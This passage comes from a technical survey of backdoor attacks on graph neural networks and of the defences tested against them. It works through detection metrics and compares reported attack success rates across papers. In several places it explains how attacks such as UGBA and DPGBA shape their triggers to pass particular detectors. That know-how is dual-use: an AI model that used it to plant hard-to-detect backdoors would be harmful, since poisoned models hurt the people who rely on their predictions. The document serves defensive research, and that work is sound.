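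Dong and colleagues later applied Neural Cleanse, which inspects the model, to four attacks on node classification. They tested their own attack as well as GTA, UGBA and an older method called EXP, which alters a node's most important features. Neural Cleanse detected none of the four, but other checks would have caught three. EXP reduces a GCN's clean accuracy on Cora by 20 points, so anyone who measured accuracy would see that something was wrong. Zhang, Lin and colleagues removed the triggers of GTA and UGBA with an outlier detector.

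### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each item a suspicion score and flag everything above a cut-off. The items may be nodes, links, whole graphs or trained models. A flagged item is a true positive (TP) if it is poisoned and a false positive (FP) if it is clean. An item that passes is a false negative (FN) if it is poisoned and a true negative (TN) if it is clean. Three ratios describe the result:

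$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of poisoned items the detector catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned.

Lowering the cut-off catches more poisoned items but also flags more clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. An area of 1 means that the detector ranks every poisoned item above every clean one, and an area of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The area is useful for comparing detectors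 because it does not depend on the choice of cut-off.

Neither the ROC curve nor its area takes account of how rare poisoned items are. Precision does. If a share *π* of the items is poisoned, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - \pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

When *π* is small, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than genuine catches.

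The outlier filter of Zhang, Lin and colleagues deletes the 3% of nodes with the highest anomaly scores before training. Cora's training graph has about 2,166 nodes, and ten three-node triggers bring the total to about 2,196, so the filter deletes about 66 nodes. Only 30 of these can be trigger nodes, so even if the filter catches all of them, it also deletes about 36 clean nodes and its precision is 45%. The next table gives the same calculation for all four datasets, using the budgets of Zhang, Lin and colleagues and three nodes per trigger.

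| Dataset | Clean nodes | Trigger nodes | Flagged | Clean nodes lost, at best | Best possible precision | Accuracy if it catches every trigger | Accuracy if it flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,166 | 30 | 66 | 36 | 45% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| PubMed | 15,774 | 120 | 477 | 357 | 25% | 97.8% | 99.2% |
| Flickr | 71,400 | 480 | 2,156 | 1,676 | 22% | 97.7% | 99.3% |
| OGB-arxiv | 135,474 | 1,695 | 4,115 | 2,420 | 41% | 98.2% | 98.8% |

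Plain accuracy is misleading because almost all the nodes are clean. The last two columns show that, on every dataset, a detector that never flags anything is more accurate than a filter that catches every trigger node.

The filter can be useful despite its low precision. Flagging 66 Cora nodes at random would catch about one trigger node on average, against 30 for the perfect filter, and losing 36 clean training nodes may hardly affect the victim model. False positives would matter more if each flagged node were a person whose account a platform was about to close. The filter also flags 3% of the nodes when there is no attack, or about 65 on a clean copy of Cora, so its flags alone are not evidence that anyone has poisoned the graph.

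Detectability also depends on which nodes count as correct detections. The ten poisoned Cora nodes carry false labels, which stay in the training data if a defender deletes only the trigger nodes. A defender might therefore want to remove the poisoned nodes too, and counting them as correct detections raises the best possible precision to 61%.

The same filter can have much higher precision at test time. Zhang, Lin and colleagues keep the cut-off from training and apply it to the test nodes and their triggers. In the common test, half of Cora's 542 held-out nodes receive triggers, which adds about 813 trigger nodes. If the filter again catches every trigger node and wrongly flags 1.7% of the others, it makes nine false alarms, and its precision is 99%. Precision rises because trigger nodes make up 60% of the data, up from 1.4% in training, and not because the detector has improved. A defender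 should expect a much smaller share of trigger nodes in practice.

### What F1 adds

Downer, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, object to accuracy for this reason. They criticise two earlier detectors of poisoned training graphs, whose developers relied heavily on accuracy, and show that the same detectors sometimes have poor F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall:

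$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot TP}{2 \cdot TP + FP + FN}$$

The formula omits true negatives, so a detector gets no credit for the many clean items it correctly leaves unflagged. On Cora, the detector that flags nothing scores 0, and the filter that catches every trigger node scores 0.63.

Downer and colleagues' detector runs GNNExplainer, which finds the part of a graph that a prediction depends on most. It computes seven signals for each graph, six of them from this explanation. One of the six is how confidently the model classifies the extracted part on its own. The seventh signal is the variance of the node degrees, which an added trigger may increase even if the average degree hardly changes. The detector flags a graph when enough signals pass thresholds set on clean graphs. Its best F1 scores were 0.911 against random triggers, 0.884 against clean-label attacks, and 0.859 against an attack designed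 to evade it.

F1 still depends on the share of poisoned items, which seems to have been very high in these tests. When the detector requires all seven signals, it flags almost nothing, so its accuracy should roughly equal the share of clean graphs. That accuracy is 53% for random triggers and 13% for clean-label attacks, which implies that about 47% and 87% of the tested graphs were poisoned, although Downer and colleagues state a poisoning rate of 20%. If 87% of the graphs are poisoned, flagging every graph gives an F1 of 0.93. Consistent with this, their average F1 against clean-label attacks rises to 0.933 at the most lenient thresholds they tried, which would flag nearly everything. The F1 of 0.884 is therefore weak evidence that the detector can recognise clean-label triggers. The result for random triggers is more convincing, because flagging everything would give an F1 of only about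 0.64.

False alarms would be a bigger problem if fewer graphs were poisoned. Downer and colleagues set each signal's threshold so that about a quarter of clean graphs cross it, and recommend flagging a graph when at least two signals cross theirs. If the seven signals were independent, 56% of clean graphs would be flagged. The real rate will differ, since several signals come from the same explanation. But at a 56% false positive rate and a 1% poisoning rate, fewer than 2% of flagged graphs would be poisoned, even if the detector caught every poisoned graph.

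### Why the success rate after a defence is not a detection rate

A defence can lower a backdoor's attack success rate without detecting anything. Yet many papers apply a defence, measure the success rate again, and treat a high result as proof of stealth. For example, *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025), which studies models pre-trained for reuse on many graphs, removes links between certain pairs of nodes and presents the remaining success rate as evidence of "strong stealthiness".

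Randomized smoothing can weaken a backdoor without detecting it. The defender makes many copies of an input, deletes random parts of each, and takes a majority vote over the model's predictions. A trigger loses some of its effect because many copies contain only part of it. In Dong and colleagues' tests on Cora, this reduced UGBA's success rate against a GAT from 94.8% to 73.8%, and GTA's against a GCN from 95.9% to 83.4%. The defence flagged no node or link as suspicious, so the detection rate was undefined. An operator would not know that an attack had taken place or which nodes were involved.

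An attack's success rate can even rise after a defence. Xing and colleagues cut links between dissimilar nodes in graphs poisoned by their own attack, which changes some of a node's features and adds no neighbours. With GraphSAGE on Cora and class 2 as the target, the success rate rose from 58.5% to 91.5%. They attribute this to the defence removing clean links, which made the trigger more influential. That is plausible, since a node with fewer neighbours depends more on its own features. The defence evidently missed the trigger, but the 33-point rise measures the side effect of cutting clean links and doesn't show how well another detector would have done.

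Removing most of the poisoned graphs also doesn't guarantee that the success rate will fall much. On AIDS, a set of molecules, Sun and Dai's attack succeeds 98.8% of the time at a 7% poisoning rate and 97.8% of the time at 1%. A detector that removed six of every seven poisoned graphs would have a recall of 86%, but would probably lower the success rate by only about one point. On NCI1, another set of molecules, the attack succeeds 99.9% of the time at a 7% poisoning rate and 74.0% at 1%, so the same recall would lower the success rate by about 26 points.

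*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports attack success rate, clean accuracy and detection recall separately. It also tests a version of an existing defence, RIGBD, that is given a perfect list of the nodes carrying triggers. If an attack still succeeds against this version, the weakness must lie in how the defence handles those nodes rather than in detecting them. Recall needs to be reported with a measure of false alarms, because a detector that flags every node has a recall of 100%.

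## What happens when high-scoring attacks face a simple detector?

In 2023 and 2024, two papers tested existing graph backdoors against two simple, general-purpose defences that don't require knowing the trigger, the target class or the poisoned nodes. Several attacks with success rates around 90% failed almost completely. Each paper also introduced a new attack that survived that paper's tests, but the 2024 tests defeated the attack introduced in 2023. Three of the four people who wrote the 2024 paper had also worked on the 2023 one.

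### Cutting links between dissimilar nodes

Dai and colleagues tested GTA on OGB-arxiv against a GraphSAGE model. It succeeded 37.4% of the time with 80 poisoned nodes and 94.8% with 2,400. They then ran GTA and both versions of SBA, each with 2,400 poisoned nodes, against two defences. Prune removes the 10% of links whose two nodes have the least similar features, measured by cosine similarity. Prune+LD also discards the labels of the nodes those links joined, because some of them may be poisoned nodes with false labels. The table gives success rates averaged over five runs.

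| Attack | No defence | Prune | Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 61.0% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| SBA-Gen | 70.8% | 31.2% | 15.3% |
| GTA | 94.8% | 1.4% | 0.04% |

GTA succeeded most often before the defence and least often after it. Its generator optimises only for success, so nothing keeps a trigger node similar to the node it joins. The SBA figures are less certain, because another table in the paper gives different success rates without the defence, 75.5% and 85.9%, for what seems to be the same experiment.

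On an unpoisoned graph, pruning lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 62.2% with Prune and to 62.6% with Prune+LD. Prune's 3.3-point drop means about 560 more errors among the 16,900 clean test nodes, though Dai and colleagues call the effect negligible. Prune cuts about 75,000 of the training graph's roughly 750,000 links, and 2,400 three-node triggers can add at most 14,400, so most of the links cut are genuine.

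UGBA avoids the defence through the similarity penalty in its generator's training:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{v}\ \sum_{(j,k)\in E_v}\max\left(0,\ T-\cos(x_j,x_k)\right)$$

Here $E_v$ contains the links inside the trigger for node *v* and the link that joins the trigger to *v*. The penalty is zero once all these links reach a similarity of *T*. Dai and colleagues compared UGBA with the older attacks in the common test, which used much smaller budgets.

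| Dataset | GTA, no defence | GTA, Prune | GTA, Prune+LD | UGBA, no defence | UGBA, Prune | UGBA, Prune+LD | Unpoisoned model's accuracy, before and after Prune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.3% | 17.6% | 18.4% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.1%, 79.7% |
| PubMed | 86.6% | 28.1% | 22.0% | 92.3% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 84.9%, 85.1% |
| Flickr | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.4% | 90.3% | 96.8% | 46.4%, 43.0% |
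| OGB-arxiv | 75.0% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 96.6% | 93.1% | 91.0% | 65.5%, 62.2% |

UGBA's success rate stayed above 90% in all eight defended tests. GTA's remaining success rate on Cora and PubMed is probably mostly the floor. Larger budgets did not help the older attacks on OGB-arxiv, where their success rates under Prune+LD stayed near 0% at every budget from 80 to 480 poisoned nodes. UGBA does need more than one trigger node. Its success rate on OGB-arxiv under Prune+LD was 65.2% with a single-node trigger and 94.0% with two nodes.

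Later work confirms that UGBA's triggers blend in with their neighbours. In *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, Prune found all of GTA's trigger nodes on Cora and none of UGBA's. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared each node's features with its neighbours' combined features. On OGB-arxiv, the average similarity was 0.83 for clean nodes, 0.80 for UGBA's trigger nodes and −0.10 for GTA's.

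UGBA's success against Prune is less impressive when their thresholds are compared. Prune removed the 10% of links with the lowest similarity, which put its cut-off at about 0.1 on Cora, 0.2 on PubMed, 0.4 on Flickr and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. Dai and colleagues set UGBA's own similarity threshold, *T*, to 0.5 on the first three datasets and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv, so the attack always aimed for a similarity at or above Prune's cut-off. When they varied *T*, it had to exceed 0.2 on PubMed and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv for the attack to survive, which matches Prune's cut-offs on those datasets. The experiment shows that a generator can satisfy this constraint and still produce effective triggers, but not that the triggers would escape a defender who measures something other than similarity.

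The cut-off can also matter when other researchers reuse the defence. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025), which attacks graph models built on language models, fixed it at 0.2. With the defence in place, GTA's success rate on Cora fell only from 67.7% to 66.1%. The models and features differed from those of Dai and colleagues, so the cut-off may not be the only reason the defence had so little effect.

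### Removing unusual nodes

Before training, Zhang, Lin and colleagues instead removed the 3% of nodes that the autoencoder DOMINANT reconstructed worst, and they applied the same cut-off at test time. The success rates below come from the common test.

| Dataset | Outlier detector | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | No | 35.2% | 45.3% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 96.7% |
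| Cora | Yes | 34.7% | 44.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| PubMed | No | 33.8% | 34.4% | 88.1% | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| PubMed | Yes | 33.3% | 33.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| Flickr | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.6% | 94.9% | 96.4% |
| Flickr | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | No | 36.0% | 43.4% | 92.5% | 98.2% | 95.1% |
| OGB-arxiv | Yes | 35.0% | 42.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.4% |

The filter reduced the success rates of GTA and UGBA to zero on all four datasets, but lowered DPGBA's by less than three points on each. It changed the accuracy of unpoisoned models by at most 0.2 points, much less than Prune did.

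Some of the undefended figures may not be new measurements. GTA's success rates on Flickr match those of Dai and colleagues on all three architectures, including the standard deviations, even though the number of poisoned nodes doubled from 80 to 160. This hardly affects the main result, because GTA's undefended success rate on Flickr would be high either way.

UGBA failed because its similarity rule ignores the length of a feature vector, which affects the result of message passing. Suppose a node and its four neighbours all have the features (1, 0), and the attacker adds a trigger node with the features (10, 17). The similarity between the trigger and the node is 0.51, which satisfies a threshold of 0.5. A trigger of (0.51, 0.86) has the same direction and similarity, but is only as long as the other nodes' vectors. If the model averages all six vectors, the result is (0.92, 0.14) with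 the short trigger, which is still close to the original node, and (2.5, 2.8) with the long one, which mostly reflects the trigger.

Optimising a generator for success therefore rewards large features, although DOMINANT tends to reconstruct such values badly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also plotted the PubMed features in two dimensions, and UGBA's trigger nodes lie far from the clean ones. Shrinking UGBA's trigger feature vectors to ordinary length and repeating the test would be a more direct check, but they do not report doing this.

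### The ranking reverses

Without a defence, UGBA has the highest success rate of the five attacks on OGB-arxiv, at 98.2%, compared with 43.4% for SBA-Gen. With the detector running, UGBA's optimised trigger never succeeds, while SBA-Gen's random trigger still succeeds 42.3% of the time, or on roughly 7,200 of about 16,900 attacked test nodes. The floor accounts for few of these successes because it is close to zero on this dataset.

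Prune gives the opposite order. In Dai and colleagues' main tests on OGB-arxiv, it reduced SBA-Gen's success rate to 0.01% and left UGBA's at 93.1%. SBA-Gen's trigger nodes look unremarkable on their own but have little in common with their neighbours. UGBA's trigger nodes have feature vectors that point in a similar direction to their neighbours' but contain unusual values. Which attack is harder to detect depends on whether the defender compares each node with its neighbours or with the whole graph.

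None of this showed up in clean accuracy. On OGB-arxiv without the detector, clean accuracy was 65.3% for models poisoned by UGBA and 65.9% for both those poisoned by SBA-Gen and the unpoisoned model. Across all five attacks, with and without the detector, it ranged only from 64.5% to 65.9%.

### Filtering only the training data

The zeros also depend on running the detector at test time. Two later papers, *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* and *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, applied this kind of outlier filter to the training data only. Each "training only" cell in the table lists their figures in that order.

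| Dataset | GTA, training and test | GTA, training only | UGBA, training and test | UGBA, training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.0% | 98.5%, 100% | 0.0% | 57.4%, 100% |
| PubMed | 0.0% | 94.9%, 97.2% | 0.0% | 52.3%, 15.5% |
| Flickr | 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.7%, 15.5% |

*Boosting Graph Robustness* reports that on Cora, the filter caught every trigger node linked directly to a poisoned node, for both GTA and UGBA. Surprisingly, both attacks still succeeded 100% of the time. The victim model had almost nothing left from which to learn the backdoor, so the triggers must have caused the misclassifications at test time largely by themselves. That would make these attacks on Cora closer to evasion than to backdoors. The result also partly supplies a control that the original papers lack, a test of the same triggers on an unpoisoned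 model.

On OGB-arxiv, the success rates were low, but the attacked nodes did not recover. *Boosting Graph Robustness* also reports a defence recovery rate, the share of attacked nodes that return to the prediction they had before the attack, and for GTA this was 0.4%. The triggers still changed nearly every prediction, but to a class other than the target. An attacker who wanted a fraudulent account to pass as genuine would have failed, but the platform would still have unreliable predictions for every account with a trigger.

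Filtering also reduced accuracy far more in this case than the 2024 results suggest. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues applied the detector to GTA on OGB-arxiv, they reported that accuracy on clean nodes fell from 65.8% to 64.9%. *Boosting Graph Robustness* reports a fall from 60.6% to 44.4%, and *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* reports a fall from 62.7% to 38.9%.

The timing seems to matter for Prune as well. GTA's success rate on Cora was 58.4% in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, which pruned only the training data, and 5.3% in *Boosting Graph Robustness*, which also pruned at test time.

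### Why effective triggers stand out

Zhang, Lin and colleagues point out that unusual triggers are easier to spot and also easier for a model to memorise. The victim model is trained on at most a few hundred poisoned nodes in these tests, and feature values that occur nowhere else in the graph help it distinguish those nodes from the rest.

DPGBA's training objective has a separate term for each side of this trade-off:

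$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_T + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_D + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_E$$

The generator is trained to minimise all three terms. $\mathcal{L}_T$ is large when triggers fail to move nodes into the target class of the surrogate model. $\mathcal{L}_D$ is large when the network that DPGBA trains against its generator can recognise the triggers. $\mathcal{L}_E$ encourages triggers that give poisoned nodes similar internal representations, close to those of genuine members of the target class. This gives the model a consistent pattern to memorise without requiring unusual feature values.

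Zhang, Lin and colleagues then removed these terms on PubMed and OGB-arxiv. Without $\mathcal{L}_D$, the attack still worked about as well when there was no defence, but the detector eliminated almost all the triggers. Without $\mathcal{L}_E$, the attack was weaker whether or not the detector was running. On Flickr, increasing *α* lowered the undefended success rate, while increasing *β* raised it. They recommend setting *α* to at least 1 and keeping *β* close to *α* so that the attack survives the detector on that dataset.

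These experiments support the idea that making triggers look ordinary lowers an attack's success rate somewhat, but they also show that an attacker can recover most of the loss. Without a defense, DPGBA's success rate is about three points below UGBA's on OGB-arxiv and equal or slightly higher on the other three datasets. DPGBA also needs only modestly more computation, with training on OGB-arxiv taking 60.6 seconds, compared with 41.8 for UGBA. A high success rate therefore doesn't reliably indicate that an attack's triggers are easy to spot.

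### The choice of detector

Each team chose a detector that its own attack was designed to pass. UGBA's penalty uses the same similarity score as Prune. DPGBA's link to DOMINANT is less obvious. A separate network evaluates triggers during training, but it learns what a real node looks like from examples selected partly with DOMINANT.

To choose these examples, Zhang, Lin and colleagues run DOMINANT on the clean graph and keep the nodes whose reconstruction error is below $\mu + \gamma\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean error and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. They set $\gamma$ to 1 on Cora and to 0.01 on the other datasets, where the lower value excludes almost every node with an above-average error. The generator thus learns to imitate nodes that DOMINANT reconstructs well. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, the errors of the generated trigger nodes are close to the average for clean nodes.

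DPGBA might therefore have learned only how to fool DOMINANT. An appendix to the paper tests the attack against five other outlier detectors (DONE, AdONE, AnomalyDAE, GAAN and CONAD), with a GCN as the victim. The success rate stayed between 90.9% and 98.6%, and no detector lowered it by more than 3.4 points. DOMINANT was the most effective of the six on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, and second only to DONE on Cora and PubMed. An attack that exploited a quirk of DOMINANT should have done worse against the others, so these results are good evidence against the narrowest form of the worry, that DPGBA can fool only DOMINANT.

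However, the appendix gives no results for GTA or UGBA against the five extra detectors, so a reader cannot tell whether these detectors would have caught any trigger. A detector that misses every trigger would produce the same table. Most of the six detectors also rely on autoencoders, so they may miss the same kinds of triggers.

DPGBA also passes this kind of filter in later papers. In *Boosting Graph Robustness*, the outlier detector found none of DPGBA's trigger nodes in the training data on any of six datasets, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on each. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* reports success rates of 90% to 94% on the original four datasets.

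The harder test for each attack is the detector designed for the other. Zhang, Lin and colleagues added UGBA's similarity penalty to DPGBA before testing it against Prune. This modified attack succeeded 88.6% to 94.7% of the time, slightly less often than UGBA on every dataset. The outlier-detector results printed beside these figures are identical, including clean accuracy, to the main results for the unmodified attack, so they most likely come from that version. If so, the paper does not show any single version of DPGBA passing both tests. Without the penalty, DPGBA's trigger nodes have little in common with their neighbours. Pan and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.09 on OGB-arxiv, compared with 0.83 for clean nodes. Prune later stopped the unmodified attack on several datasets.

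## Does passing one defence predict passing the next?

An attack that passes one defence may fail completely against the next. Pan and colleagues ran four attacks against four defences under a single protocol. The table gives the attacks' success rates on OGB-arxiv. Prune and the outlier filter are the simple defences from 2023 and 2024, and RIGBD and CoGBD are newer. SPEAR is a 2025 attack that changes a node's features without adding nodes or links.

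| Attack | No defence | Prune | Outlier filter | RIGBD | CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 92.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UGBA | 99.1% | 92.7% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| DPGBA | 96.8% | 0.2% | 96.9% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| SPEAR | 96.6% | 98.9% | 72.6% | 96.6% | 0.0% |

Two attacks pass Prune, but their results against it don't predict how they fare against the outlier filter. One almost never survives the filter, while the other still succeeds nearly three-quarters of the time.

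### RIGBD deletes links at random

*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, introduced RIGBD. Its six authors include all four designers of DPGBA. Prune and the outlier filter check for unusual features, whereas RIGBD measures how much a node's prediction depends on a few of its links.

The defender first trains an ordinary GCN on the poisoned graph, backdoor included. The defender then deletes each link with probability 0.5, runs the model on what is left, and repeats this *K* = 20 times. The suspicion score of node *i* is

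$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{KL}\left(p_i,\ p_i^{(k)}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the model's prediction on the full graph and $p_i^{(k)}$ its prediction in round *k*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. Suppose there are two classes, and a poisoned node's probability for the target class falls from 90% to 10% when its trigger disappears. That round adds 1.76 to the node's score. A clean node that slips from 90% to 80% adds only 0.04.

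During scoring, each layer of the model uses a node's neighbours but not the node itself. Otherwise, deleting links would shift weight from the neighbours to the node, and clean predictions would change too. The RIGBD paper proves that, when the node is left out, random deletion does not change a layer's expected output for a clean node.

Deleting one link at a time would be slower on dense graphs, and it would miss a trigger joined to its target by two links, because either link alone keeps the backdoor active. With random deletion, a single trigger link disappears in about 10 of the 20 rounds. Two links disappear together in about 5 rounds and three in about 2.5, so extra links weaken the signal but do not remove it.

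Next, the defender ranks the labelled nodes by score and takes the label of the top node as the target class, *t*. The suspects, *S*, are the nodes ranked above the first point where two nodes in a row have other labels. The final model minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \in S} \log f(v_i)_t + \sum_{j \notin S} \text{CE}\left(f(v_j), y_j\right)$$

The first sum gets smaller as the model becomes less confident that the suspect nodes belong to the target class, so the model learns to avoid that class when a trigger is present. The second sum is the usual cross-entropy loss on the remaining labelled nodes.

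Removing the triggers from the training data would be less effective. When Zhang and colleagues tested DPGBA's triggers on a GCN trained without them, the triggers still succeeded 34.7% of the time on Cora and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv, where guessing evenly among the classes would give 14.3% and 2.5%. Without a defence, DPGBA succeeds 97.7% and 95.6% of the time, so the backdoor flips about 96% and 95% of the nodes that the triggers alone would not. Most of DPGBA's success on these two datasets therefore comes from the poisoning.

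Across six datasets, RIGBD reduced GTA, UGBA and DPGBA from between 75% and 100% to at most 0.34%. Clean accuracy was never more than 1.1 points below the undefended model's. (Some entries for Cora read 0.01%, which cannot be an exact average, because one success in five runs of about 270 attacked nodes would already be 0.07%. They are best read as zero.)

A success rate near 0% on Cora is far below the 34.7% for a model trained without triggers, which suggests the final model has learned to treat the trigger as evidence against the target class. The defence can therefore work without finding every poisoned node. On OGB-arxiv, RIGBD found 84.9% of GTA's 565 poisoned nodes and missed about 85. With only two rounds and a 10% deletion rate, it found 17.4% of DPGBA's poisoned nodes, yet the attack's success rate was 1.86%. When the experimenters deleted the same nodes and trained normally, about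 80% of the attacks succeeded.

### Three papers disagree about RIGBD

Two papers from May 2026 reran RIGBD against the same three attacks. Their results, next to the original ones, are hard to reconcile.

| Dataset | Attack | RIGBD's own paper | Pan and colleagues | *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GTA | 0.0% | 9.7% | 57.7% |
| Cora | UGBA | 0.0% | 13.2% | 92.5% |
| Cora | DPGBA | 0.0% | 12.4% | 75.5% |
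| PubMed | GTA | 0.0% | 2.3% | 77.9% |
| PubMed | UGBA | 0.0% | 11.8% | 95.5% |
| PubMed | DPGBA | 0.0% | 1.6% | 95.9% |
| Flickr | GTA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.7% |
| Flickr | UGBA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Flickr | DPGBA | 0.0% | 9.8% | 85.7% |
| OGB-arxiv | GTA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| OGB-arxiv | UGBA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OGB-arxiv | DPGBA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 61.5% |

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* attributes the gap to RIGBD's sensitivity to the attack's settings. In one example, UGBA's remaining success rate rises from 0.44% to 92.44% when the number of poisoned nodes drops from 40 to 10 and a pruning threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The number of poisoned nodes could explain the results on Cora and PubMed, where this paper poisoned a quarter as many as the other two, but not those on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, where all three papers poisoned the same number.

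The paper also suggests that dense triggers keep enough links after random deletion to stay active. This is plausible for DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, where each trigger has three links to its target. But GTA has the highest remaining success rate on that dataset, even though the paper describes its triggers there as acting through a single node.

RIGBD's way of choosing the target class may be part of the problem. If a clean node from another class ranks first, the final training step suppresses the wrong class and leaves the backdoor intact. A few such failures in five runs would produce averages such as 44.7% or 61.5%. Reporting the result of each run and the class RIGBD picked would test this explanation.

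### Defences that combine several signals

In *DShield*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, Yu, Ma and colleagues tried to stop both false-label and clean-label attacks, which leave different traces.

DShield trains one model on the labels and another without them. A node with a false label has content that does not match its class, so the first model places it closer to genuine members of the target class than the second does. DShield measures this difference for each pair of nodes with the same label. A clean-label attack creates no such mismatch, but the attacks that Yu and colleagues studied alter node features, and the backdoored model relies heavily on the altered features. DShield therefore also compares which features drive each node's prediction.

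It combines the two sets of distances and clusters the nodes of each class, assuming the attacker controls at most half of them. It treats nodes outside the main cluster as suspects. A further test identifies the classes whose suspects differ most from their other members, and the final model learns not to assign those suspects their recorded labels.

Yu and colleagues report testing 21 attacks on seven datasets and two victim models, GCN and GAT. The attacks appear to be 12 on node classification, four on graph classification and five adaptive ones. With a GCN, DShield reduced UGBA's success rate from at least 93% to at most 3.5% on each of the four node datasets. It kept the success rates of two clean-label attacks, GCBA and PerCBA, to at most 8.1%.

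It did less well in a few cases. GB-FGSM, which adds a single trigger node, still succeeded 35.7% of the time on OGB-arxiv. On PubMed, SBA still succeeded 35.9% of the time, and the TRAP attack's success rate fell only from 48.3% to 45.8%. Backdoors may explain little of the success on PubMed, because in four of the five adaptive tests on that dataset, models trained on clean data assigned 38% to 40% of attacked nodes to the target class.

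*Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* (2025) introduces MAD (Multidimensional Anomaly Detection), which checks feature values, the model's internal representations and its predicted probabilities, then prunes anomalous nodes and links. The paper reports considerably lower attack success rates than earlier defences, with a slight loss of clean accuracy. DPGBA's triggers had passed six outlier detectors in 2024, but the paper's preliminary analysis on PubMed found that their feature means differ sharply from those of normal nodes. The paper also argues that RIGBD should miss clean-label attacks, because a poisoned node that already belongs to the target class will probably still be classified that way without its trigger, so its prediction changes little.

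PRAETORIAN, the defence in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, is based on the premise that a trigger must influence its target strongly enough to outweigh the genuine neighbours. The attacker can spread that influence over many trigger nodes or concentrate it in a few, and PRAETORIAN has one score for each case.

To compute the internal score, PRAETORIAN hides a node's features and tries to reconstruct them from the surrounding graph. Triggers with a repeated pattern are easy to reconstruct, so a small error is suspicious, whereas in DOMINANT a large error is. The external score measures how much the predictions for a node's neighbours change when its features are hidden. PRAETORIAN combines the scores, passes them along links to the labelled nodes, and finds the largest gap in the ranking. It acts only if at least five nodes above the gap share a label. It then removes the suspected nodes and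 trains the model against the backdoor, much as RIGBD does.

Across four attacks and four datasets, the average success rate fell from 85.0% to 0.55%, and the highest remaining rate was 3.7%. Clean accuracy averaged 0.6 points below that of models trained on clean graphs. Neither score was enough alone, since GTA kept a 96.0% success rate on OGB-arxiv when only the internal score was used, and DPGBA kept 88.1% on PubMed with only the external score.

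PRAETORIAN also raised very few false alarms on graphs with no attack, flagging an average of 3.2 nodes on OGB-arxiv, 2.2 on PubMed and none on Cora or Flickr. Its flags are therefore much better evidence of poisoning than those of the outlier filter, which always flags 3% of the nodes.

### Triggers inside a node's own features

SPEAR changes about 2% of a node's features, with a minimum of five, and leaves every link in place. Pan and colleagues report that its success rate against RIGBD was 62.3% on Cora, 90.0% on PubMed, 99.99% on Flickr and 96.6% on OGB-arxiv. Deleting links cannot remove SPEAR's trigger because it is in the node's own features, which RIGBD's scoring step also largely ignores.

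Pan and colleagues designed CoGBD (Consistency-guided Graph Backdoor Defense) in response. It looks for nodes whose features do not fit their neighbourhood by training a model to reconstruct each node's features and the combined features of its neighbours, and to align the two. It treats the 3% of nodes with the largest errors as suspects. CoGBD cuts the links of unlabelled suspects, which may be trigger nodes. For labelled suspects, it trains the model to be less confident in their recorded labels, with weights meant to limit the harm from false alarms.

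CoGBD was tested against GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and SPEAR on four datasets. It reduced the attack success rate to 0% in most cases, and the highest remaining rate was 7.3%, for SPEAR on PubMed. Pan and colleagues describe it as the first defence to work against both subgraph triggers and feature triggers. DShield arguably did so earlier, since Yu and colleagues had already tested it on SBA, GTA and UGBA as well as on attacks that alter only features.

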